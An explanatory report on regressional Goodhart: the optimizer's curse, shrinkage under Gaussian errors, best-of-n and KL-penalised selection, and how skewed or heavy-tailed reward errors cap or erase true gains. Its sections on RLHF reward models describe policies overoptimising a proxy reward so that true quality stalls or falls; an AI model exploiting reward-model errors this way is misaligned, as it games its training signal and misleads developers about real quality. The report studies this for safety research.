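# Regressional Goodhart under non-Gaussian reward errors

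## What is regressional Goodhart, and what exactly is lost?

Regressional Goodhart is the gap between a score and the thing it measures that appears when someone chooses by the score. Almost every measurement contains some error, so the option with the highest score is more likely than the rest to have an error in its favour, and its real worth tends to fall short of its score. The name combines regression to the mean with Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The popular version of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

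Suppose that 100 job candidates are equally good, and that an interviewer scores each of them with an independent error drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 100 overstates its candidate's quality by about 2.5 on average. An employer who hires the top scorer gets someone exactly as good as the other 99. With 10,000 candidates, the average overstatement rises to about 3.9. Both figures come from the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives for the expected largest of n such errors.

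Write U for the *proxy score*, the measured quantity that someone selects on; V for the *true value*, which is what the selector actually wants; and X for the *error*. Then

U = V + X.

This equation is true by definition, since anyone can define X as U minus V. Its substance comes from the assumptions made about how widely X spreads, how often it takes extreme values, and whether it depends on V. X can usually be assumed to average zero, because a constant error shared by every option does not affect the ranking. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which uses the same sum, acknowledges that V and U may be the fundamental quantities and X an artificial remainder. This concern is strongest when different kinds of options have different kinds of error.

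### Regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Statisticians and economists knew the effect under other names long before anyone connected it with Goodhart. The oldest of these names is regression to the mean. A pupil's exam mark reflects both knowledge and luck on the day. If the ten pupils with the best marks in a year group sit a second exam, they keep their knowledge but not their good luck, so their average tends to drop. The ten worst tend to improve for the same reason.

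In auctions, the effect is called the *winner's curse*. In a simple example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus some Gaussian noise. A bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, but the winner probably bid too much. *The Optimizer's Curse*, which named the decision-analysis version, cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding in high-risk situations. Economists have since applied the term outside auctions. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) applies it to the best policy in a randomized trial and to the investment strategy with the best past returns.

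*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) puts the point in its most general form. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, the decision maker should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because of the selection. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average. So the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value, and the winner's own true value cannot exceed that. The argument does not require the errors to be Gaussian, independent or equal in size.

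Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their numerical examples, in which the expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. When the options are equally good and have independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, it is 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four, and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which gives about 2 for 30 options.

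Expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ and when the errors are correlated. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper reported 0.22. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced the mistake to their simulation, and the corrected disappointments are substantially larger throughout.) If the values are spaced 3 apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. As an example of correlated errors, if an interviewer overrates all the candidates by the same amount, selection does not amplify the error.

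Picking the top score can still be the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, states that the curse lies in an overly optimistic naive estimate of the payoff, not in bad decisions. In the example of the 100 candidates, the employer loses nothing by hiring the top scorer but overestimates the person hired.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

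Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, and the word "regressional" belongs to their scheme.

- *Regressional*: selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, offers the case of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone.
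- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low beyond its design limit, so that its top readings stop tracking wind damage.
- *Causal*: the person in charge intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: somebody else, with other goals, takes advantage of the metric. In the (perhaps legendary) colonial Indian case, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

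Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four and write that "it cannot be avoided" because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal in the tail. Their verbal definition does not mention the distribution of the error, but the "simple model" they attach to it defines the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise. They add that options above a high threshold still have a better true value than options in general, which holds in the Gaussian model but does not follow from the definition.

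*Embedded Agency* is more optimistic, suggesting that the regressional variant seems the easiest of the four to beat because one can "just use Bayes". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different losses. Someone who knows the distributions of value and error can mark every score down so that the winner's value no longer falls short of its score on average, as Smith and Winkler propose. But marking down 100 candidates by the same increasing rule doesn't change their order, so if noise pushed the best candidate down to fifth place, it stays there.

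### Shortfall, regret and a fall in true value

This report distinguishes three quantities. The *shortfall* is the average amount by which the selected option's score exceeds its true value. The *regret* is the true value lost by selecting on U instead of V at the same selection strength. With 100 candidates, it is the true value of the best candidate minus that of the highest-scoring one. A *fall in true value* occurs when harder selection gives an option with lower true value than milder selection would have.

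Usage in the literature is loose. Ben-Haim, for one, uses "regret" for what is here the shortfall. The cleanest separation comes from work on A/B tests, in which a firm tries several versions of something and adopts the winner. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, link the quantities by an identity, which in the present terms reads

shortfall = (winning score − best true value available) + regret.

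With 100 equally good candidates, the shortfall is 2.5 and the regret is zero, because no candidate was better than the one chosen. In Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, a wrong choice loses either 1 or 2 in true value. The analyst chooses wrongly 27% of the time, so the regret is at least 0.27, or at least half the shortfall of 0.54. Berman and colleagues conclude from their identity that a correction can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate was the best guide to which version to adopt, even when it was a poor guide to how well that version would do.

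A large shortfall or regret does not imply that selection has done harm. Suppose the 100 candidates now differ, with true values and errors that are independent and Gaussian, each with standard deviation 1. Half of the winner's lead over the average score is then real, by the standard shrinkage formula for Gaussians. The winner's true value is about 1.8 above average, the shortfall is also about 1.8, and the regret is about 0.7. With 10,000 candidates, the shortfall rises to 2.7 and the regret to 1.1, but the employer gets a better employee, 2.7 above average instead of 1.8. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with the general observation that picking the highest score remains the best strategy when true value and score are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated.

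In another of Arbital's examples, choosing the action with the highest estimated worth does worse than choosing at random, although every estimate is unbiased and every individual error is Gaussian. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five more are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. Choosing among the ten at random yields −$5 on average. A short calculation shows that choosing the highest estimate selects one of the bad five about nine times in ten, for an average of roughly −$17. Taken over all ten actions together, the errors are far from Gaussian, because half have a standard deviation fifty times that of the rest, and the worst actions have the wider errors.

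That last feature is essential to the result. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that selecting on the score can push the expected true value below that of a random pick only if the error depends on the value. Independent errors can still do damage, since the gains from moderate selection may disappear as selection gets stronger.

So the shortfall is nearly universal. It requires only that the errors average zero, differ across options, and are large enough to affect the ranking. Whether true value ever falls as selection tightens is a separate question that depends on the shape of the error distribution and how the errors relate to V.

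### Reward models and three ways of selecting

Much of the current interest in the question comes from the training of language models. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and the developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model (the *policy*) so that its answers score higher. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants, one that replaces the human judge with an AI and one that uses automatic checks such as unit tests. In all three methods, training optimizes U, although the developers want V.

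Experiments suggest that true value can fall in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model, the gold score first rose and later fell. They inferred that either the errors violated the Gaussian assumptions or another Goodhart mechanism was involved. Whether such a fall still counts as regressional is disputed.

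The meaning of "optimising harder" depends on the procedure, and three idealised procedures cover most of the theory. The simplest is a *threshold*: keep every option that scores above some level t and draw from those at random. Manheim and Garrabrant use this model, as do Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, who note that it could describe an agent content with any action that is good enough. Selection is stronger when a smaller fraction of the options is kept.

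*Best-of-n* draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so n measures the strength of selection. The hiring example works this way. Developers use it with language models by generating n answers to the same question and returning the one that the reward model scores highest.

The remaining procedure, *maximising reward minus a KL penalty*, is the usual idealisation of RLHF. It needs a measure of how far training has moved the model, and the standard one is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler). For an optimised distribution P and a starting distribution Q it is

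KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more likely P makes that output than Q did. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as P concentrates on outputs that were rare under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training then seeks the policy with the highest value of

(expected U) − β × KL(policy‖starting model).

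A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and lowering β selects harder. Multiplying each output's starting probability by exp(U/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the optimal policy, when one exists. This is called *exponential tilting*.

KL divergence also gives a common scale for the other two procedures. Keeping the top fraction p of a continuous score gives a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 4.6 nats for the top 1%. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats at n = 100. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods.

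The methods also differ in how much more likely they can make any one output, which matters a good deal once errors can be extreme. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was, and a threshold makes none more than 1/p times as likely. A KL penalty sets no such limit. It depends on the average log-ratio, so a policy that very occasionally produces an output that was originally extremely rare may incur only a small penalty.

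### Tails and skew

The *tail* of an error distribution is the probability of an error larger than x, for large x. Only the upper tail matters here, because we select for high scores.

A distribution is *light-tailed* if this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential function. Adult height is an example, because some people are much taller than average but nobody is three times as tall. The Gaussian is also light-tailed, and its tail thins out very quickly. Of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred are at least five above it.

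A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than every exponential as the value grows. Home insurance claims behave roughly like this, with many burst pipes and a few fires that cost more than all the pipes together. Many proofs require the distribution to be *subexponential*, a slightly stricter property which means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, it is almost always because one of them is large.

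A *power-law* tail is a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a). The number a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. City populations follow a power law fairly well. With an index of 2, about 64% of the draws that exceed 4 also exceed 5, compared with fewer than 1% for the Gaussian.

A *skewed* distribution stretches further on one side than the other. Train arrival times are skewed, for example, because trains are seldom more than a minute early but are occasionally an hour late. Skew and tail heaviness are separate properties. An exponential distribution is strongly skewed but light-tailed, and a symmetric distribution can have heavy tails on both sides.

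These shapes matter because they determine how a high score is most likely to arise. When V and X are both Gaussian, an extreme value of either is so improbable that a high U most likely comes from a moderately high V and a moderately high X. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, a high U most likely comes from a single enormous error and a quite ordinary V. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) covers both cases for a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law, whereas power-law discrepancies with a thicker tail than the goal's produce a strong form, in which the measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Kwa and colleagues call the limiting case *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which the proxy score grows without limit while the expected true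 value returns to its level before selection.

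## How large is the loss when value and error are both Gaussian?

When value and error are independent and both Gaussian, the loss is a fixed proportion of the gain in score. With equal variances, as in the example of the 100 candidates, half of any lead in score reflects true value, however extreme the score. True value therefore keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but more slowly than the score.

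### The shrinkage formula

The average true value of an option with score u is

E[V | U = u] = mean of V + (u − mean of U) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The left side is the expected value of V given that U equals u, and Var is variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction on the right is the *shrinkage factor*, written k below. Suppose exam marks average 60, pupils' knowledge has a standard deviation of 8 marks, and luck on the day has a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 64 and 36, so k is 0.64. A pupil who scores 85 is 25 marks above average. On average, 16 of those marks come from knowledge, so the best estimate of the pupil's knowledge is 76.

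The proof uses the quantity W = V − k × U. The covariance of V and U is Var(V), because the error is independent of V. The covariance of W and U is therefore Var(V) − k × Var(U), which is zero for the k in the formula. Because W and U are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. So learning that the score is u leaves the average of W at (mean of V) − k × (mean of U). Adding back k × u gives the formula.

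Because W is independent of the score, true values also scatter around the line by the same amount at every score, with variance Var(V) × Var(X) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). In the exam example, the standard deviation of this scatter is 4.8 marks, whether a pupil scored 50 or 95.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the result with a picture. Plotted with score on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical axis, the options form an elliptical cloud. The average true value at each score follows a straight line through the leftmost and rightmost points of the ellipse. This line is flatter than the ellipse's long axis, which one might expect it to follow. With equal variances, it rises by 0.5 for each extra point of score, while the long axis rises by 0.62. Because the line is straight and slopes upwards, every extra point of score adds the same amount of true value on average.

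### Why the variances set the split

A high score can come from a high value, a high error, or some of both. For Gaussians, the natural log of the probability density falls by v²/(2Var(V)) for a value v above its mean, and by x²/(2Var(X)) for an error x. Because these terms are squared, a high score is much more likely to come from two moderate deviations than from one large one.

Suppose value and error each have variance 1, and their sum, the score, is 6 above average. A value of 3 and an error of 3 each lower the log density by 4.5 nats from its peak, or 9 in total. A value of 6 with no error lowers it by 18 nats, so that combination is about 8,000 times less probable. At the most probable split, a small increase in value would lower the log density as much as an equal increase in error, which happens when value and error are in the same ratio as their variances. Gao and colleagues describe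 this split as optimisation power going partly into the true reward and partly into selecting on noise, in proportion to the two variances.

The loss depends on variances, so small errors reduce the gain less than they would if it depended on standard deviations. An error with half the standard deviation of the true value removes a fifth of the gain rather than a third, while an error with twice the standard deviation removes four fifths.

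### Errors that are small but not Gaussian

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues prove the formula for a Gaussian true value and an independent error that is either Gaussian or always within a small distance δ of its mean. The formula is exact when the error is Gaussian. In the other case it is approximate, and the inaccuracy shrinks faster than Var(X) as δ goes to zero.

Their proof for small errors passes through an approximation that does not yet use the Gaussian shape of V. With both means set to zero, it is

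E[V | U = u] ≈ u + Var(X) × f′(u)/f(u),

where f is the density of the true value and f′ its slope. Above the average, f slopes downwards, so options slightly worse than u are more common than options slightly better than u. A score of u is then more likely to come from a slightly worse option with a lucky error than from a slightly better one with an unlucky error. For a Gaussian, f′(u)/f(u) equals −u/Var(V), and the result matches the shrinkage formula when Var(X) is small.

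From the formula they infer that errors of these two kinds cannot by themselves make true reward fall as the proxy score rises. For Gaussian errors the inference is immediate, because k is positive. For bounded errors it needs one more step, since a formula that is only approximately right could hide a small dip. When V is Gaussian and independent of X, differentiating the conditional average gives

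slope of E[V | U = u] = 1 − Var(X | U = u)/Var(V).

An error that stays within δ of its mean has a variance of at most δ² at every score, so the slope is positive everywhere if δ is smaller than the true value's standard deviation.

Larger bounded errors can break the rule. Suppose that candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a coin toss sends each candidate to one of two examiners. One examiner scores everyone 3 above their true value, and the other scores everyone 3 below. An employer who keeps everyone scoring above −3 gets nearly all of the generous examiner's candidates and the better half of the harsh examiner's, and their average true value is 0.27. Raising the bar to 0 removes nearly all of the harsh examiner's remaining candidates, who have above-average true values, and the average falls to 0.01. At a bar of 3 the average rises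 to 0.80, because the bar now separates the generous examiner's better candidates from the worse ones. The error in this example is symmetric, bounded and independent of the true value, yet raising the bar still lowers the average true value over part of the range.

### Choosing the best of 1,000

In best-of-n selection with n = 1,000, the highest of the independent draws from a Gaussian averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If true value and error both have variance 1, the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. The shrinkage factor is one half, so the winner's true value averages 2.29, a shortfall of 2.29 from its score. Selecting on true value directly would give an average of 3.24, so the regret is 0.95.

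The following averages are for the best of 1,000 as the size of the error changes and the standard deviation of the true value stays at 1.

| Standard deviation of error | Winning score | Winner's true value | Shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 1.79 |

The winning score goes up as the measurement gets worse, so an employer who compared two interviewers by the scores of the people they recommended would prefer the less accurate one. The shortfall also grows much faster than the regret, because noise can raise the winning score without limit, while the regret can't exceed the 3.24 gain from perfect selection.

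The fraction of the attainable gain that survives is the correlation between U and V, which for independent errors is

ρ = σ_V/σ_U,

where σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of value and score. With equal variances, ρ is 0.71, and 2.29 is 71% of 3.24. The percentage is the same for 10 candidates or 10 million. Expressed as a number of candidates, though, the waste is severe. Choosing the best of only 56 candidates by a perfect measure would also give an average true value of 2.29, so the noise has made the other 944 interviews worthless.

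### The square-root law for KL divergence

Selection by a KL penalty has an equally simple solution. If U is Gaussian, exponential tilting raises its mean by Var(U)/β and leaves its variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance, whose means differ by s, is s²/(2Var(U)). Solving for s gives the gain in score over the starting average:

gain in U = σ_U × √(2KL).

Tilting changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of true values among outputs with the same score. The shrinkage formula therefore still applies, and multiplying by k gives

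gain in V = ρ × σ_V × √(2KL).

Tilting on the true value itself would have gained σ_V × √(2KL), so the surviving fraction is again ρ.

When value and error each have a variance of 1, a KL divergence of 2 nats raises the score by 2.83 and the true value by 1.41. Doubling both gains takes 8 nats, and doubling them again takes 32. Both gains are straight lines when plotted against the square root of KL, and the gap between the lines is the shortfall. Gao and colleagues plot their results on this scale. They interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and the slope of the initial, linear part of the true reward's curve as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

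For Gaussian scores, no method can gain more than tilting does at the same KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that if the starting model's rewards have *sub-Gaussian* tails (roughly, no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ), then no policy can gain more than σ × √(2KL) on average. Tilting a Gaussian reaches this bound. Best-of-n comes close, gaining 91% of the bound at n = 2 and 94% at n = 1,000. The bound applies to true value as well as to scores, so if the starting model's outputs had Gaussian true values, even optimizing against a perfect reward model would give diminishing returns. For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to KL.

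Real training runs roughly follow the predicted line. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the reward model's score rose approximately in proportion to the square root of KL. It explains this by noting that when training changes the policy only slightly, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, whatever the distribution of the scores. A straight line on a plot of score against the square root of KL is therefore weak evidence that scores are Gaussian. It is no evidence about the error, since the proxy score can follow the line whether or not the true value also rises.

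The fit is also imperfect. Gao and colleagues found a bend in the proxy scores at low KL. Their best-of-n scores curved slightly downwards on the square-root scale, enough for a straight line to fit badly, whereas Gaussian scores would curve very slightly upwards. They also point out that training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without improving the score. A run that does this falls below the Gaussian line even if the scores are perfectly Gaussian.

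### How correlation can vanish while value keeps growing

In one respect, a Gaussian proxy does stop being a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* asks how well the score still tracks true value among the options that survive selection. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. If someone keeps only the top fraction α by score, then for very small α the correlation between score and true value within that group is approximately

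1 / (ε × √(2 ln(1/α))).

This goes to zero as α does, but extremely slowly, because it depends on α only through the square root of a logarithm. By the paper's rule of thumb, the correlation holds up as long as α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). If the error is a tenth as large as the true value, that means keeping more than about one option in 5 × 10²¹, which any practical selection would do. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 61%, so the correlation falls almost as soon as selection begins.

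For equal variances of 1, the standard formulas for a Gaussian cut off at a threshold give exact figures.

| Options kept | Correlation of score and true value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |
| Top one in a million | 0.18 | 3.50 |

The correlation falls by three quarters while the average true value keeps rising. Similarly, entrance marks may hardly predict who gets the best degree at a very selective university, because everyone there had excellent marks. The university could still do better by selecting on marks than by admitting applicants at random.

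Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. Correlation depends on how much the scores in a group vary, and harder selection concentrates them just above the threshold. In the top 0.1%, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.37, compared with 1.41 among all options. The standard deviation of true values at any given score stays at 0.71, which is large enough to obscure the effect of the remaining differences in score. The average true value still rises with harder selection because it depends on the group's average score rather than the spread of its scores.

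The correlation among the top scorers is therefore a poor warning of harm, because it only shows how well the score can still rank them. An employer with ten excellent candidates, among whom score and true value have a correlation of 0.2, should find another way to choose between the ten but has no reason to regret how they were shortlisted.

*On Goodhart's law* uses "weak Goodhart" when the correlation between the proxy and the true value is near zero at high proxy values, which groups the Gaussian case with cases in which the true value stops rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) later separated the two. It calls the effect *benign* when the correlation goes to zero but the expected true value still climbs towards its maximum, as happens when value and error are independent Gaussians. It keeps "weak" for cases in which the expected true value stays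 below some lower ceiling.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The first assumption is that error and true value are independent. It can be relaxed somewhat for Gaussian variables, since Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the effect stays benign when the two are correlated, provided the true value varies more than the error. Other kinds of dependence are more dangerous, as in Arbital's example of ten actions, where the worst actions had the widest errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes independence as a really strong assumption that real plans are likely to violate. More complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate, so value and error both vary more among them. Dependence can also help, as with formal proofs, where a computer can check a very good answer efficiently.

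The exact line and the constant share both require Gaussian errors, but true value can grow without limit under some other errors too. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, the best policy under a KL penalty has a higher true value than the starting model, and its true value can be arbitrarily large. This result describes what strong optimisation can reach, so true value can still dip on the way, as in the example of the two examiners. With heavy-tailed errors, even strong optimisation can fail to increase true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* warns against using a Gaussian toy model by default, because Gaussian tails are much lighter than those of most things and the difference changes the qualitative conclusion.

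The shape of the true value's distribution gets less attention. In Gao and colleagues' approximation for small errors, the amount to deduct from a high score depends on how quickly good options become rare. If the true value is Gaussian, they become rare faster and faster, and the deduction grows in proportion to the score. If it is exponential with mean 1, they become rare at a constant rate, and the deduction is Var(X) at every high score. If it has a power-law tail, the deduction shrinks towards zero as the score rises, so the highest scores are the most trustworthy.

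The opposite problem arises when the true value has a ceiling. Suppose an answer is either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0) with equal probability, and a reward model adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. An answer that scores 3 is right 92% of the time, and one that scores 6 is right 99.6% of the time. More selection never makes the answers worse, but of those three extra points, less than 0.1 is true value and the rest is error.

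## How does a skewed error change the result?

When the error is Gaussian, the variances of value and error determine the loss, but when it is skewed, the loss also depends on the direction of the skew. If the rare large errors overrate an option, strict selection gains much less true value than the Gaussian formula predicts. If they underrate it, strict selection gains more.

### Three examiners with equally large errors

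Suppose candidates' true values are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and three examiners score them. Each examiner's error is independent of the true value and has mean 0 and variance 1. Let Z be a draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

- The right-skewed examiner's error is Z − 1. He marks 63% of candidates too low, though never by more than 1, and marks a few far too high.
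- The Gaussian examiner's error is a standard Gaussian.
- The left-skewed examiner's error is 1 − Z. She is usually a little generous, never by more than 1, and marks a few candidates far too low.

The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 for all three examiners. The shrinkage formula gives a candidate who scores 4 an expected true value of 2.0, which is correct only for the Gaussian examiner.

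If the right-skewed examiner gives a score of 4 when the true value is v, the error is 4 − v. The density of that error is proportional to exp(v) for v up to 5. Multiplying it by the Gaussian density of true values gives a curve proportional to exp(v − v²/2), which is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The cut-off at 5 is four standard deviations above this mean, so it hardly affects the expected true value, which is 1.0.

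For the examiner with left-skewed errors, the density of the required error is proportional to exp(−v), and v must be at least 3 because she never overmarks by more than 1. Multiplying this density by the Gaussian density of v gives a Gaussian curve with mean −1, cut off below 3. The average of the remaining part is 3.2.

About 1.1% of candidates reach a score of 4 with the right-skewed examiner, 0.23% with the Gaussian one and 0.03% with the left-skewed one. Because these fractions differ, it is fairer to compare average true values when the employer keeps the same fraction of candidates in each case.

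| Candidates kept | Right-skewed error | Gaussian error | Left-skewed error | Selecting on true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 0.97 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 1.00 | 1.88 | 2.45 | 2.67 |

When the employer selects the top half of candidates, the direction of the skew makes no difference, and both skewed examiners do slightly better than the Gaussian one. Under stricter selection, the direction matters a great deal. At the top 1%, the regret is 1.67 with the right-skewed examiner, 0.78 with the Gaussian one and 0.21 with the left-skewed one. With the right-skewed examiner, going from the top 10% to the top 1% gains almost nothing. An employer who knew only the variances, or only the correlation across all candidates, could not tell which regret to expect.

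The right-skewed examiner is the best of the three at finding the weakest candidates. He never marks anyone down by more than 1, so a very low score from him reliably indicates a low true value. The true values of his bottom 1% average −2.45, which mirrors the +2.45 average for the left-skewed examiner's top 1%.

### A formula for any independent error

When the true value is Gaussian, one formula covers every independent error:

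E[V | U = u] = mean of V − Var(V) × d/du log f_U(u),

where f_U is the density of the scores. The derivative measures how quickly scores become rarer near u, in proportional terms. The faster they thin out, the more of a high score is true value.

The derivation takes two steps. The density of scores at u is the average, over all possible errors x, of the Gaussian density of V at u − x. The slope of a Gaussian density at v is the density itself times −(v − mean of V)/Var(V). Differentiating the average therefore gives

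f_U′(u) = −f_U(u) × (E[V | U = u] − mean of V) / Var(V),

and rearranging gives the formula. The error may have any distribution at all. As *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) points out, adding a Gaussian variable makes the density of the sum positive and differentiable whatever the other variable looks like.

Statisticians call this *Tweedie's formula*, because Herbert Robbins credited it to Maurice Tweedie in 1956, although *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023) mentions an earlier attribution to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. They normally use it with the roles reversed, for a Gaussian error and a true value of unknown distribution. It then reads

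E[V | U = u] = u + Var(X) × d/du log f_U(u).

Gao and colleagues' approximation for small errors has the same form, but uses the density of true values instead of the density of scores. *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) describes the correction as moving an observation towards regions where observations are more common. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), the statistician Bradley Efron proposed the correction as a remedy for the overestimation that results from selecting the largest of many estimates.

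Multiplying the first formula by f_U and integrating over all scores above a threshold t gives the average true value of the options kept:

E[V | U > t] = mean of V + Var(V) × f_U(t) / P(U > t).

The fraction at the end is the *hazard rate* of the score, which is the density at the threshold divided by the probability of exceeding it. The table of examiners uses this version of the formula. The top 1% of the right-skewed examiner's scores begins at 4.1, where the density and the probability are both almost exactly 0.01, so the average true value is 1.00.

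Three kinds of upper tail lead to three different outcomes as the score rises.

**A Gaussian tail gives steady growth.** The log density of a Gaussian score U is a downward parabola with slope −(u − mean of U)/Var(U) at u, so the formula reduces to the shrinkage formula.

**An exponential tail gives a plateau.** Suppose the density of large errors is proportional to exp(−λx). Scores then have the same tail, because a Gaussian true value is much less likely to be extreme than the error is. As the score rises, the slope of its log density settles at −λ, and the expected true value levels off at λ × Var(V) above average. An exponential error with standard deviation s has λ = 1/s, so halving s doubles the height of the plateau. If s is a tenth of the true value's standard deviation, the plateau is ten of the true value's standard deviations above average, and no practical selection would reach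 it.

**If the error has a power-law tail, the expected true value returns to the average as the score grows.** With tail index a, the density of large scores is roughly proportional to u^(−a−1), and the slope of its logarithm is −(a + 1)/u. The expected true value is then about (a + 1) × Var(V)/u above average. With an index of 3 and a variance of 1, the excess is roughly 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. The same result holds for many non-Gaussian distributions of the true value, but the proof is longer.

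Skewness is only a rough guide to which of these outcomes occurs, because only the error's upper tail matters under very strict selection. The Laplace distribution has identical exponential tails on both sides, so its skewness is zero, yet a Laplace error with variance 1 produces a plateau at 1.41. A left-skewed error with an upper bound produces no plateau, even if its lower tail follows a power law.

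The second derivative of log f_U gives the spread of true values at each score. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) explains this for the usual case of Gaussian error. Here the variance of V at a score of u is Var(V) + Var(V)² × d²/du² log f_U(u). Among candidates who score 4, true values have a standard deviation of 0.22 with the left-skewed examiner, 0.71 with the Gaussian one and 1.00 with the right-skewed one, which is the same as among all candidates. A score of 4 from the right-skewed examiner therefore leaves the estimate as uncertain as before, although it raises it by 1.

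### The plateau when true value is not Gaussian

An exponential tail has a similar effect on other distributions of true value. At a high score u, the density of the error u − v is proportional to exp(λv), so the density of V given that score is the original density multiplied by exp(λv) and rescaled. This density doesn't depend on u, so two options with very high scores have the same expected true value even if one scores far above the other.

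The height of the plateau depends on the distribution of V. If true values lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with the same standard deviation, the average true value levels off at 0.74, compared with 0.5 for an option chosen at random. For this kind of true value and error, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers is exactly zero once selection is strict enough. If answers are either right or wrong with equal probability, an exponential error with standard deviation 1 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by e ≈ 2.72, and the probability never exceeds 73%. With a Gaussian error with the same standard deviation, the probability reached 99.6% at a score of 6.

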